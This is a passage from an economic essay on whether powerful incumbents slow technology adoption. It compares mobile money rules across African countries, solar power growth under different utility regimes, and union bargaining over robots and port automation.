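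The audit protected M-Pesa. It found that the service moved 17 billion shillings in August 2008 but held a net deposit of only 203 shillings per customer, as Okoth reported in the Kenyan press. People sent money through M-Pesa but kept very little there, so the Treasury could say it saw no evidence of competition with banks. In a survey of 3,000 users, more than 80 per cent were happy with the service.

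Timing probably mattered as much as the audit. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the old producer secures a barrier before the newcomer arrives. Kenya's banks were still seeking one when M-Pesa had about five million customers, more than all the banks combined. Any minister who closed M-Pesa would have angered those customers. The Kenyan state also owned 35 per cent of Safaricom after selling some of its shares in 2008, so a barrier would have cost the Treasury money.

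Most accounts of this fight come from the winning side. The Alliance produced its case study with the central bank. The Brookings commentary, which praises Kenya's officials for resisting the lobby, is by someone who had earlier written a paper with Ndung'u. The officials may well deserve the praise, but they had unusually little power to block mobile money.

### Similar banks, different rules

In other countries, banks, or regulators who preferred banks, shaped the rules before any phone company had customers who would defend it. All the figures below come from Evans and Pirchio, who drew on several data sets. The years given for each country are the time since mobile money started there, as of the count.

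| | Kenya | Ghana | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could run the service | Phone companies | Groups of banks | Banks and others, but not phone companies | Banks |
| Registered users, % of adults | 102 (7 years) | 36 (5 years) | 7.5 (2 years) | 7.3 (8 years) |
| Agents per 10,000 adults | 48 (7 years) | – | 3.7 (2 years) | 1.1 (8 years) |
| Bank branches per 100,000 adults, 2012 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
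| Adults with a bank account, 2011 | 42% | 29% | 30% | 54% |

Kenya's figure of 102 per cent is above 100 because some Kenyans had more than one account. The Nigerian figure is from an early stage, but Kenya had already signed up about a quarter of its adults after two years. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria had almost the same density of bank branches, so the size of the banks can't explain why their results differ so much. The rules, however, favoured banks more in some of these countries than in others.

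### Ghana before and after 2015

In 2008 Ghana's central bank ruled that only groups of at least three banks could issue electronic money and recruit agents. A bank that paid to train agents would have had to share them with its partners, so none had much reason to pay. In practice, according to CGAP's *Unintentional Consequences*, phone companies built the agent networks and did the marketing while the banks held the money. After three years Ghana had about 350,000 active accounts. Tanzania, which had started only a year earlier, had about 8 million by then.

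Ghana's central bank began drafting new rules in 2013 and published them in July 2015, after some of the largest banks resisted. The rules let phone companies issue electronic money through wholly owned subsidiaries. The share of Ghanaian adults with a mobile money account rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to 39 per cent in 2017, while Tanzania's rose only from 32 to 39 per cent, according to CGAP's *How Ghana Became One of Africa's Top Mobile Money Markets*.

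The years before the change make that result less clear. The transaction figures come from Ghana's central bank, as reported by MyJoyOnline and in Oxford Business Group's *New guidelines in Ghana legitimise mobile money as a payment system*. The 2015 figure for active users comes from Financial Inclusion Insights' *Ghana*, and those for the other years come from CGAP.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 |
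|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions (millions) | 30 | 36.8 | 106.4 | – | – |
| Value (billion cedis) | 0.17 | 2.4 | 11.6 | – | – |
| Active users or accounts (millions) | 0.35 | – | – | over 4 | over 11 |

Transactions nearly tripled in 2014, while the old rules were still in force. Phone companies may have invested because they could see what the central bank was drafting, as British investors put money into electricity while Parliament was still debating the 1888 amendment. Elly Ohene-Adu, who led the reform at the central bank, says the phone companies were waiting for it and then "just spread their wings". But the service may also have reached critical mass without the reform. The number of active users grew by roughly 1.2 million a year before the reform and 3.5 million a year after it, but adoption that follows an S-curve would speed up in a similar way even if the rules stayed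 the same. The reform probably added to a boom that had already begun.

Ghana's banks don't seem to have suffered. Their number of account holders rose from 7.9 million in 2013 to 12.9 million in 2015, according to tralac's *Mobile financial services in Ghana* (2016).

### Nigeria's late reversal

Nigeria's rules let banks and some other companies issue mobile money, but shut out phone companies, which already had a shop or kiosk in almost every town. In October 2018 the central bank created a licence that phone companies could obtain, the payment service bank, but its terms were strict. TechCabal's *Airtel Nigeria wants a slice of ₦20.7 trillion mobile money market* (2025) reports that payment service banks can't lend, must place at least a quarter of their operations in rural areas, and need 5 billion naira of capital, compared with 2 billion for other operators. TechCentral, a South African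 news site, reported that banks lobbied intensely while MTN, the largest phone company, waited for approval. MTN and its rival Airtel got approval in principle only in November 2021.

Mobile money from phone companies struggled in Nigeria even after they were allowed to offer it, so exclusion was not the only obstacle. MTN launched its service in 2022 and lost 2.5 million active wallets in 2024, 46 per cent of the total. Its chief executive called the loss part of a change of strategy (TechCabal's *MTN’s MoMo PSB resets strategy as active wallet users decline by 46%* (2025)). By then Nigerians were paying through OPay and Moniepoint, two financial technology companies with their own networks of street agents. In November 2025, WeeTracker's *Nigeria’s Top Telcos Struggle To Sell Mobile Money In Crowded Market* (2025) found little enthusiasm for the phone companies' services.

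Reforms that eased the licensing of agents and let in more non-bank companies raised the number of agents in Nigeria from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022, according to Storchi (2026), in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, written for the phone companies' trade association, the GSMA. Adoption therefore sped up after the banks' privileges shrank, as the incumbent hypothesis predicts. But the old rules had long kept phone companies out, and the beneficiaries were mostly other firms, which had filled the gap before the phone companies arrived.

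### M-Pesa closes in South Africa

South Africa was the richest African country in Evans and Pirchio's sample, and only banks could run mobile money there. Vodacom, a phone company in the Vodafone group, launched M-Pesa with a local bank in 2010, tried again with another bank in 2014 and closed the service in 2016. Vodacom had hoped for ten million customers but had well under 100,000 active ones.

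The rules may have had little to do with mobile money stalling in South Africa. More than half of adults there already had a bank account, bank branches were twice as dense as in Kenya, and shops took cards. In neighboring Zimbabwe, which had light rules and a weak banking system, almost half of adults had registered for mobile money within two years. The two countries differed in both rules and need, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered. The regional gap has lasted. Storchi counts 193 million accounts active each month in East Africa in 2025 and 5 million in Southern Africa.

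### What the cross-country studies add

Evans and Pirchio studied 22 countries and call heavy regulation "generally fatal" to mobile money. They judged that mobile money had taken off strongly in eight of the countries and failed in another eight, while the rest had weak growth or too little data. Seven of the eight successes had light rules, and seven of the eight failures had heavy ones, usually with banks in charge.

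Their own country notes show a less clear pattern. Bangladesh allowed only banks to run the service, yet more than a fifth of adults had registered within three years. Burkina Faso, counted as a failure, and Côte d'Ivoire, counted as a success, had the same regional rules on electronic money. The two services started in the same month, but Burkina Faso's was measured after two years and Côte d'Ivoire's after five, and Côte d'Ivoire's had needed almost four years to take off. Storchi now places Burkina Faso in the top category for the prevalence of mobile money, so some of the failures were probably just slow to take off.

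Evans and Pirchio also found that the countries where mobile money succeeded were poorer, with a median GDP per head of $1,007 against $2,296 where it failed, and they say their data can't separate the effect of light rules from that of poor infrastructure. Their figures on bank access are mixed. The typical success had fewer bank branches than the typical failure, about 5.5 per 100,000 adults against 9.6, but more adults with bank accounts, about 33 per cent against 25. If mobile money spread mainly because people lacked banks, account ownership should have been lower in the successes, although some of the services had been running for years by the time it was surveyed.

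*Are the effects of mobile money regulation gender neutral?* (Lopez, 2021) reports a larger GSMA study of almost 50,000 people in 46 countries in 2017. It uses an index that scores each country's rules on 26 criteria, such as who may issue electronic money and how strictly agents must check identity. After controlling for individual and country characteristics, people in countries that score ten points higher are 3.2 percentage points more likely to use mobile money. Letting companies other than banks issue it is one of the criteria with a significant effect of its own.

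Lopez presents this as a correlation, not proof of cause. The large number of people makes the study look stronger than it is, because everyone in a country lives under the same rules and the study covers only 46 sets of rules. The GSMA's members also benefit from the rules that score well. Even at face value, the effect is modest. At that rate, Ghana's 26-point rise in account ownership would have required a gain of about 80 points on the index, so either the one rule that Ghana changed mattered far more than the average item, or other factors caused much of the rise.

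*The impact of regulation on the spread and growth of mobile money* (Masoetsa, Thamae and Sekantsi, 2025) compared each of 16 African countries with its own past between 2011 and 2018. It found that mobile money spread further as rules became more favourable, and that the rules on who gets authorised and on identity checks mattered most. Comparing countries over time gives better evidence than a single snapshot. But mobile money boomed in Ghana before the country's reform, and that boom would support the case for regulation only if drafting the new rules had itself changed what companies did.

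### One incumbent against another

Safaricom was Kenya's dominant phone company, and its rival Zain complained that the central bank favoured it because of its size. Zain's own money transfer service, Sokotele, launched in 2007 under the same central bank and the same gap in the law, and failed. Light rules allowed both services to start, but Safaricom had the customers and dealers to reach critical mass. So one could read Kenya's case as a strong incumbent from one industry beating a weak incumbent in another.

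Having a dominant phone company seems to speed up adoption of mobile money, but it isn't necessary. Tanzania had several phone companies of comparable size and still reached mass use, though it took three to four years, which was among the slowest of the successful countries. In Nigeria, MTN's size didn't help while the rules kept it out of mobile money.

Safaricom soon behaved like the banks it had beaten. In 2014 Equity Bank, a large Kenyan bank, got a licence to offer phone banking on a thin SIM card that customers stuck on top of their existing one. Safaricom warned of fraud and sought help from politicians, who recommended suspending the approval. According to African Business' *Is Safaricom’s M-Pesa ready and able to go it alone?* (2024), M-Pesa handled 35.9 trillion shillings ($267 billion) in the 2023 financial year, and the central bank wanted to split it from Safaricom to supervise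 it properly.

Ethiopia's state telephone company signed up mobile money accounts quickly despite being a monopoly. It launched its service, Telebirr, in May 2021, before any rival operator had opened, and registered more than 40 million accounts in about three years, roughly one for every two adults. The state also owned the country's largest bank, so it did not have to settle a dispute between the banking and telephone industries. Registration is a weak measure of adoption, however. In Storchi's report, the World Bank's survey team used data from 2024 and still listed Ethiopia among the countries where mobile money was in its "early stages". A state monopoly can hand out accounts very quickly, as Ethiopia's did with mobile phones, but getting people to use them takes longer.

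### Banks as the carriers

Mobile money is one way to replace cash, but by the early 2020s it wasn't the largest. India let phone companies offer mobile money only under a bank's lead, and after six years about 1 per cent of phone users were active customers of the leading service. Then in 2016 a company owned by the banks launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people use a choice of phone apps to move money between bank accounts. By late 2025 UPI handled more than 20 billion payments a month. In Brazil the central bank opened an instant payment system, Pix, in November 2020, and about two-thirds of adults had used it by early 2022.

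Both systems required users to have bank accounts. India's government opened hundreds of millions of basic accounts from 2014, and the share of adults with an account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to almost 90 per cent in 2024. Most Brazilians already had an account. A poor country with few bank branches couldn't have copied either system in 2007.

Estimates of mobile money use in these cases also depend on who is counting. The World Bank (2025) surveyed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies and found that 40 per cent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 per cent in 2021. In Latin America the share rose from 22 to 37 per cent, which implies well over 150 million account holders. Storchi counts only 58 million registered accounts there, because the GSMA excludes services that are just another way into a bank account. Latin Americans mostly use mobile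 money alongside a bank, while one in five adults in Sub-Saharan Africa has only a mobile money account.

Rich countries mostly had no use for either kind of service at first. Heyer and Mas (2012) note in *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* that electronic payment schemes there, apart from debit cards, routinely failed because customers already had plenty of ways to pay. This close-predecessor effect required no lobbying by banks, and it explains the stall in South Africa at least as well as the rules do.

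India and Brazil fit the simple form of the incumbent hypothesis less well. Their banks were large, profitable and close to the regulator, yet people took up digital payments faster than in most countries with weak banks. But the banks didn't get to choose. Brazil's central bank required every institution with more than 500,000 accounts to join Pix and made transfers free for individuals, and India's system let apps from Google and other outside companies connect to bank accounts. The banks kept the deposits but lost much of the contact with customers, which is close to what Kenya's banks had feared. In these cases, influence over the state mattered more than size, and regulators willing to overrule big incumbents got results as quickly as those facing only small ones.

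## Does solar power spread fastest where electricity companies are weak?

Electricity companies have good reason to resist solar panels even when no customer leaves. A household with panels usually stays connected to the grid and buys power in the evening, so the company sells less but still has to pay for its wires and power stations.

Much of rural Africa has no electricity company to oppose solar power, and some companies elsewhere have little influence on the state. But a large, well-connected company can still supply expensive, unreliable power. People would buy solar panels because of this poor supply however much political influence the company had, so poor supply is a separate cause from weak opposition.

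### What a utility loses

Suppose a utility has 1,000 customers who each buy 300 units (kilowatt-hours) a month. Fuel costs 20 rupees a unit. Wires, staff and power stations cost 6 million rupees a month regardless of sales, which adds another 20 rupees a unit, so the price is 40. Then some customers install panels and buy only 100 units each:

| Customers with panels | Units sold | Price per unit (rupees) | Monthly bill without panels (rupees) |
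|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 260,000 | 43 | 12,900 |
| 500 | 200,000 | 50 | 15,000 |

As the price of electricity rises, the amount panels save their owner grows from 8,000 to 10,000 rupees a month, so each price rise attracts more buyers. People in the industry call this the utility death spiral.

How a utility compensates households for spare solar power affects the speed of the spiral. Under net metering, a household that sends 100 units to the grid at midday can take 100 back at night for free. The utility loses 40 rupees in revenue on each unit and saves 20 in fuel. Under net billing, the utility pays a lower price for the midday units and charges the full price for units used at night.

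Utilities argue, with some justification, that net metering makes poorer customers pay for richer ones. Pakistan's government estimated that net-metered customers had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto others by December 2024, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*. But the spiral there has been mild so far. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid generation fell by only 3 per cent between the financial years 2023 and 2025, which would add less than one rupee to the price in the example above. Pakistani tariffs rose by nearly 140 per cent between 2021 and 2025, so something else caused most of the increase.

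### Pakistan's rooftops

By June 2025 Pakistan had an estimated 38 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels on roofs, farms and factories. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor at full power, though panels average about a sixth of their maximum output. Owners installed 27 GW of these panels in two years, as much as the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in the country. Other estimates of the total are lower. A study of satellite images gave 27.5 GW, and a survey of 5,300 homes and businesses gave 33 GW. China had shipped 47 GW of panels to Pakistan by June 2025.

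Poor electricity supply explains a lot of this. Jones and colleagues put grid electricity at about 40 rupees a unit for most homes and shops, solar power with a medium-sized battery at 20, and power from a diesel generator at 120. In the early 2010s, some customers went without power for 12 to 18 hours a day. Panel prices also fell by about 60 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to government figures in Bilal's *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW* (2026).

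Most buyers of solar panels in Pakistan needed nothing from their electricity company. Only customers who want credit for spare power, known as net metering, have to register. REN21, an international renewable energy network, cites a projection of 6.3 GW of net-metered panels for June 2025, about a sixth of the total. About four-fifths of the solar capacity on farms has no grid connection. The share of tubewells with solar pumps rose from almost zero in 2022 to 61 per cent in 2025, with most of these pumps replacing diesel.

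Under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, Pakistan tried to bring factories back to the grid by putting a levy on the gas they burned to make their own electricity. Many bought solar panels instead, and industry's use of grid electricity fell by 6 per cent in two years.

Large solar farms, which need a grid connection and a buyer, barely grew. WRI, a research institute, counts only 0.7 GW of them. TaiyangNews' *Pakistan* says projects never materialised because of the country's economic and fiscal troubles, even after developers and the state renegotiated prices. The state was already paying for fossil-fuel plants that it couldn't fully use, according to a government report described in Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026). It therefore had little reason to contract for more supply.

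### After Pakistan cut the payments

In February 2026 Pakistan replaced net metering with net billing for new customers. *Pakistan Clears 11,695 Solar Backlogs* (Silva, 2026), a post on a site that campaigns for solar owners, describes an earlier proposal to cut the payment from 26 to 13 rupees a unit.

Registered capacity grew by 0.28 GW a month in the ten months to April 2025, then by about 0.12 GW a month until June 2026. The slowdown may have begun before the rule took effect. The switch also left a backlog of 11,695 applications, but at 10 or 20 kilowatts each, those would add only 0.1 or 0.2 GW in total.

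Panel imports fell less. An analyst quoted by INP, a Pakistani news agency, estimates them at about 18 GW in 2025, or 1.5 GW a month. In the first four months of 2026, Pakistan imported less from China than the Philippines, which imported 4.1 GW according to PV Tech's *Chinese import figures presage major acceleration in Philippines rooftop solar* (2026), so Pakistan averaged at most about 1 GW a month. China's cancellation of its export tax rebates unsettled the market in the same period, so the new rule can't have caused the whole drop. Later months are hard to interpret. According to Fang (2026), an analyst at the consultancy InfoLink, Pakistan's imports jumped to 1.76 GW in June because traders expected a higher sales tax, then fell to 0.81 GW in July.

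Jones and colleagues expect lower payments to push households towards batteries rather than back to the grid. If a household earns 13 rupees for a spare unit at midday and pays 40 for one at night, storing the spare unit is worth 27 rupees. They put the cost of storage in 2025 at $65 per thousand units, or about 18 rupees a unit, though a home battery probably costs more. ESS News' *Pakistan imports 4.6 GWh of BESS in 2025* (2026) reports that the country's battery imports rose 220 per cent from 2024 to reach that total. The Express Tribune's *Battery storage imports cross 4.5GW in H1* (2026) suggests that imports in the first half of 2026 nearly matched those for all of 2025, if the headline means gigawatt-hours.

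### South Africa and places without a grid

South Africa's state company, Eskom, has long generated most of the country's electricity. It was a strong incumbent in size and influence, but it couldn't supply enough power, and there were power cuts on most days of 2023. Eskom's estimate of rooftop solar capacity rose from about 1 GW in March 2022 to 4.4 GW in June 2023.

The government also raised the size at which a private generator needed a licence from 1 megawatt to 100 in 2021, and removed the limit in 2023. This helped mines and factories, but household systems are hundreds of times smaller than 1 megawatt and had never needed a licence. Regular power cuts ended in March 2024, yet South Africa still imported 3.7 GW of Chinese panels in the year to June 2025, according to PV Tech, so high electricity prices probably kept demand going.

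Power cuts alone have a mixed effect on solar adoption. *Impact of power outages on the adoption of residential solar photovoltaic* (2025) found that longer recent cuts made an area more likely to get any new household solar. Where people installed it, longer cuts were associated with fewer panel-only systems. This makes sense because ordinary grid-connected panels switch off when the grid does, so a household that wants power during cuts also needs a battery.

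People with a bad grid, or none, still need money to buy solar panels, and the poorest customers of the worst utilities have the least. This is why rural Africa does not lead in solar power, even though many people there have no electricity company to serve them. Companies sell small solar kits to people no power line reaches, who pay in daily instalments, often by mobile money. Chinese panel exports to Africa reached 14 GW in the first seven months of 2026, up 57 per cent on a year earlier, but the amounts per person are small. In the year to June 2025, Nigeria, where the grid is notoriously unreliable, imported about 7 watts of panels per person, while South Africa imported nearly 60. Pakistan imported nearly 70 in 2024.

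### Fights in American states

In the United States the grid mostly works, so payments for spare power matter more. Leah Stokes's book *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) follows clean-energy laws in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. She argues that utilities often misjudged the effects of a law when it passed, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Once they saw the effects, they tried to weaken the law through legislators, regulators, courts and public campaigns. The parent company of Arizona's largest utility admitted in 2019 that it had spent $10.7 million on the state's 2014 elections, in which voters chose members of the commission that sets the utility's prices.

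American utilities fought back late, as Kenya's banks did, and by then solar installers and their customers could lobby too. At the end of 2015, Nevada's regulator cut payments for rooftop solar power and raised fixed charges for solar customers, including those who already had panels. Large installers left the state, and solar applications fell by about 90% within months. In 2017 the legislature restored most of the payment.

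In April 2023, California cut its payments to new solar customers for surplus electricity by about three-quarters, and new household solar capacity fell by about 45 per cent in 2024. The utilities had pushed for the cut, but so had consumer advocates worried about customers without panels. As in Pakistan, many of the households that still bought panels added batteries.

A utility's assets affect what it opposes. Many US states split power generation from the wires in the 1990s and early 2000s. The political scientist Joshua Basseches says in Route Fifty's *Why some power companies support climate laws, but others don’t* (2023) that utilities without power plants are "not necessarily an obstacle" to renewable energy laws. A company that owns only wires loses sales to rooftop panels but not to solar farms.

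### Spain and Indonesia

In October 2015, Spain introduced a charge on electricity that people generate and use themselves. Regulated prices had failed to cover the electricity system's costs for years, leaving a debt of more than €25 billion, and the government wanted panel owners to keep contributing. Critics called the charge the "sun tax". Owners of the smallest solar systems were exempt from part of it, but they faced heavy paperwork and couldn't sell their surplus.

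A new Spanish government repealed the charge in October 2018 and introduced simple credits for surplus power in 2019. Spain's solar trade association, UNEF, counted 122 megawatts of new self-consumption systems in 2017, 236 in 2018, 459 in 2019 and 596 in 2020. Installations had already nearly doubled in the last year of the charge, so falling panel prices would have brought growth anyway. Installations reached about 2,500 megawatts in 2022, when electricity prices soared, and fell by about a third in 2023 as electricity prices came down, with no change in the rules.

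Indonesia's state electricity monopoly, PLN, has long-term contracts that oblige it to pay coal plants whether or not it needs their power. It limited many rooftop solar systems to 10 or 15 per cent of the capacity of a customer's connection, despite a ministry rule that allowed far more. In 2024 the government ended credits for surplus rooftop power and set quotas for new systems. At the end of that year Indonesia had less than 1 GW of solar capacity for about 280 million people.

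### State monopolies that built fast

Vietnam also has a state monopoly, EVN, and similar sunshine and cheap grid power. In 2017 the government ordered EVN to buy electricity from solar farms for 20 years at 9.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour if they were running by the end of June 2019. Another fixed price, mainly for rooftops, ran to the end of 2020. EVN's monopoly was equally strong throughout, but solar capacity grew from about 0.1 GW at the end of 2018 to more than 16 GW two years later, and construction almost stopped when the fixed prices expired.

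In China, state-owned companies run the grid and built most of the large solar farms. The country added 315 GW of solar in 2025, more than half of the world's total, according to Patel's (2026) *Chart*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief. New projects could get a fixed price until June 2025, and developers connected 93 GW that May and 14 GW in June. Because developers hurry to finish projects before a deadline, comparing half-years is fairer than comparing those two months. Installations in the first half of 2026 were 66 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*.

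| Rule change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan cuts payments, February 2026 | 1.5 GW of panels imported a month (2025) | At most 1 GW a month (January–April 2026) |
| Spain repeals its charge, October 2018 | 236 MW a year (2018) | 459 MW a year (2019) |
| Vietnam's fixed prices end, December 2020 | About 11 GW a year (2020) | Almost none (2021) |
| China's fixed price ends, June 2025 | 198 GW in half a year (early 2025) | About 67 GW (early 2026) |
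| Germany cuts its fixed price, 2012 | About 7.5 GW a year (2010–12) | 1.9 GW a year (2014) |

Most of these rules set a price, so the changes show that investors respond to money, not that incumbents had lost influence. Germany comes closest to a test of influence. Its laws of 1991 and 2000 forced grid companies to connect renewable generators and buy their power at fixed prices. The utilities were large and rich, but legislators overruled them, and they lost when they challenged the rules in court.

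Australia also had large electricity companies. It gave households an up-front discount on panels, had high grid prices, and ended up with panels on about a third of its houses. Countries where strong utilities had to accept solar power have far more of it per person than countries where customers fled a bad grid:

| Country | Solar capacity per person, 2024 or 2025 (watts) |
|---|---|
| Australia | about 1,400 |
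| Germany | about 1,200 |
| China | about 850 |
| Vietnam | about 170 |
| Pakistan | about 150 |
| Indonesia | under 4 |

Sunshine can't explain the order of countries, because a panel in Pakistan produces about 50% more electricity than one in Germany. Income explains part of it. Pakistan overtook much richer countries in how fast it adds solar, but not in total capacity.

### What the cross-country studies find

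Comparisons of many countries can adjust for some of these differences. Grafström, Halvarsson and colleagues, in *Electricity market structure and consequences for wind and solar power*, model a dominant company that raises newcomers' costs, for example by restricting their access to the grid. If a solar farm would break even at 50 euros per megawatt-hour and these obstacles add a fifth to its costs, it isn't worth building until the price reaches 60.

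The study then tested this on the 27 countries of the European Union from 2000 to 2022, controlling for lasting differences between countries, such as sunshine, and worldwide trends, such as panel prices. The largest producer's market share had no significant effect on the share of wind and solar capacity. However, the study did not control for the price customers paid for grid power, and market share measures a company's size rather than its influence. Grid access did seem to matter, and in the model, one way a dominant company keeps rivals out is by restricting that access.

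Other studies do find that opposition matters. Grafström and colleagues cite a study of 27 formerly communist and other transition countries, where those with weaker competition tended to have less renewable power. Marques, Fuinhas and Manso (2010) found that the coal, oil and gas lobby held back renewables in Europe between 1990 and 2006. But they measured the lobby's strength by how much electricity came from those fuels, and a country that gets more of its power from coal will get less from renewables even if coal companies never lobby. *The political drivers of renewable energies policies*, also on the European Union, found that lobbying by manufacturers slowed renewables. Manufacturers buy electricity, so this opposition came from customers who feared higher bills.

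State ownership doesn't seem to slow adoption in Europe. *State ownership and technology adoption* (2022) covers 202 established utilities that built power plants between 2005 and 2016. State-owned utilities put 33 per cent of their investment into renewables other than hydropower, compared with 11 per cent for private ones. The gap opened after 2009 and was wider in countries with good regulation and little corruption. Legal Planet's *Will public power advance decarbonization?* (2022) reports no link between public ownership and renewable capacity across American states, but says that reducing utilities' monopoly can help.

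### Bad supply or weak opposition?

None of these studies separates the effects of bad supply and weak opposition, but the Pakistani figures allow a rough estimate. Net metering was the part of the boom that electricity companies could most easily have blocked, and it covered about a sixth of capacity in mid-2025. Some of those customers would have bought panels without it, so the companies' failure to stop it earlier directly accounts for at most a sixth of the total. Expensive, unreliable grid power and cheap panels account for most of the remaining five-sixths.

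The government would have needed a much harsher barrier to block the rest. Solar power with a battery cost half as much as grid power, so a tax would have had to double its cost to make it as expensive as the grid. Increasing the sales tax on panels from 10 to 18 per cent, which traders feared in 2026, would have raised only the price of the panels, by about 7 per cent. The incumbent hypothesis predicts that a harsh barrier is needed to block a technology far better than the one it replaces.

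Where the grid is reliable, opposition from electricity companies has more influence on how fast solar spreads. Cuts to payments for rooftop solar in Nevada and California reduced new household installations by 50% to 90%, at least temporarily, while the electricity supply stayed much the same. The cuts had this effect because, without the payments, rooftop power there was only slightly cheaper than grid power.

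Neither explanation accounts for much of the spread of solar farms. A farm has to go through the grid owner, so Pakistan built few despite its weak supply. Vietnam built them even though it had a strong monopoly. Their spread depended mostly on whether the government was willing to guarantee a price and order the grid to connect them.

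## Do workers and licensed professions slow automation and AI?

Electricity companies, banks and telephone monopolies defend something they own, but most people AI threatens, such as drivers, radiologists and lawyers, would be defending their own work. They can resist through bargaining or legal barriers. Workers can bargain with an employer that buys the machine, and strike if the terms are bad. Taxi drivers can't bargain with a driverless-taxi company that doesn't employ them, so they have to ask the state for a legal barrier. Licensed professions already have one, because the law reserves their work for them.

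### Robots and an ageing workforce

The best evidence on what happens when workers can bargain comes from industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts them, and its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the total for 2025. The IFR compares countries by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The densities below come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), which report the IFR's latest release. The union figures are approximate shares of all employees.

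| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Employees in a union |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 13% |
| Singapore | 873 | – |
| Germany | 469 | 15% |
| Japan | 452 | 16% |
| Sweden | 392 | about two-thirds |
| Denmark | 352 | about two-thirds |
| United States | 323 | 10% |
| China | 193 | no independent unions |
| World | 152 | – |

Sweden and Denmark are highly unionized but don't rank near the bottom in robot density, which suggests that unions don't keep robots out. National membership rates also understate union power in Germany, where collective agreements cover about half of employees, and in South Korea, where members are concentrated in the large manufacturers that buy most of the robots. China's rank is less certain than the others, because the IFR had put it at 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers for 2023, ahead of Germany, before switching to census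 data that count far more factory workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, explain much of the ranking by age. Robots mostly replace physical work, which people under about 55 do. When that group shrinks relative to older people, its wages rise and robots become worth buying. The test covers 60 countries from 1993 to 2014:

yearly rise in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = β × ageing + controls

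Ageing here means the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The estimated coefficient on ageing, β, is 0.73 (standard error 0.22), with controls that include region, income, population and schooling. Germany's ratio was expected to rise by roughly 0.2 more than America's, which implies that Germany would add about 0.15 more robots per 1,000 workers each year, or three more over the whole period. That is half the difference in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing alone explains 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption across all 60 countries.

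Causation could run the other way, since a country with good factory jobs attracts young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not a response to robots, and got a slightly larger estimate of 0.78. Ageing also had no effect on the adoption of computers or manual machine tools, so the result doesn't just reflect older countries having more modern economies.

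Acemoglu and Restrepo then added measures of union bargaining, employment protection and labour taxes. The effect of ageing barely changed, and these institutions were associated with more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo presume this is because unions raise wages, which makes machines more attractive. Any resistance from unions was evidently too weak to cancel that effect.

### Trading machines for job security

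A second reason is probably that a union and an employer can make the kind of deal that newcomers and incumbents usually can't, because a union contract is enforceable. If the firm breaks the spirit of the contract, the union can strike when it expires.

An ageing workforce makes job guarantees cheap to keep. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers and new machines could do the work of 200. If 40 people retire each year, the firm can cut those 200 jobs in five years by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. If only 15 retire each year, it takes more than thirteen years. Germany and South Korea are ageing fast, so their employers can offer job guarantees that would be expensive in a younger country.

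Using German employment records from 1994 to 2014, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, while service jobs grew by about as many. Workers already in the affected plants mostly kept their employer, often in a different job. The loss fell instead on young people who had no say in the bargain and whom the factories would otherwise have hired.

Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, had a dispute of this kind in 2026 over its plan to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reports that in January the union said no robot could enter a workplace without its agreement. The union also described the robots as a way of cutting labour costs, so its objection was about income.

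Strikes followed from July, including the first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, though Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives only "more than 1 trillion". Under the August settlement, Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers over two years and keep the union informed about new technology, and the union accepted robotics as necessary. Members approved the deal with 61.55 per cent of 31,166 votes (헤럴드경제, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결*, 2026).

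Hyundai nevertheless plans to use Atlas first in America, at its plant in Georgia. The robot is due to start sorting parts there in 2028 and to help with assembly by 2030. Hyundai has announced no date for Korea. The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028 robot rollout* reports that the Georgia plant has no union and that only 3.8 per cent of the state's workers belong to one. The plant is also new and hiring, so its workers have less to fear, and Hyundai wants to make more cars in America anyway. The Korean union has probably affected which country gets the robots first, though it may not have changed how many Hyundai will eventually use.

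### Docks

American dockworkers won stricter limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, the union for the East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 and signed a new contract in March 2025. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025), and employers must consult the union before they buy equipment. It also raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63.

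The contract does allow machines that need some human involvement. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* says employers may introduce limited automation if they guarantee union jobs, and Husch Blackwell (2025), a law firm, mentions semi-automated cranes that stack containers. These terms suggest that the union objected to losing work, and Fortune (2025) reports that it feared semi-automated cranes would replace its members. If the objection had been about safety, the contract would have set a standard for accidents, but it bans full automation however safe the equipment is.

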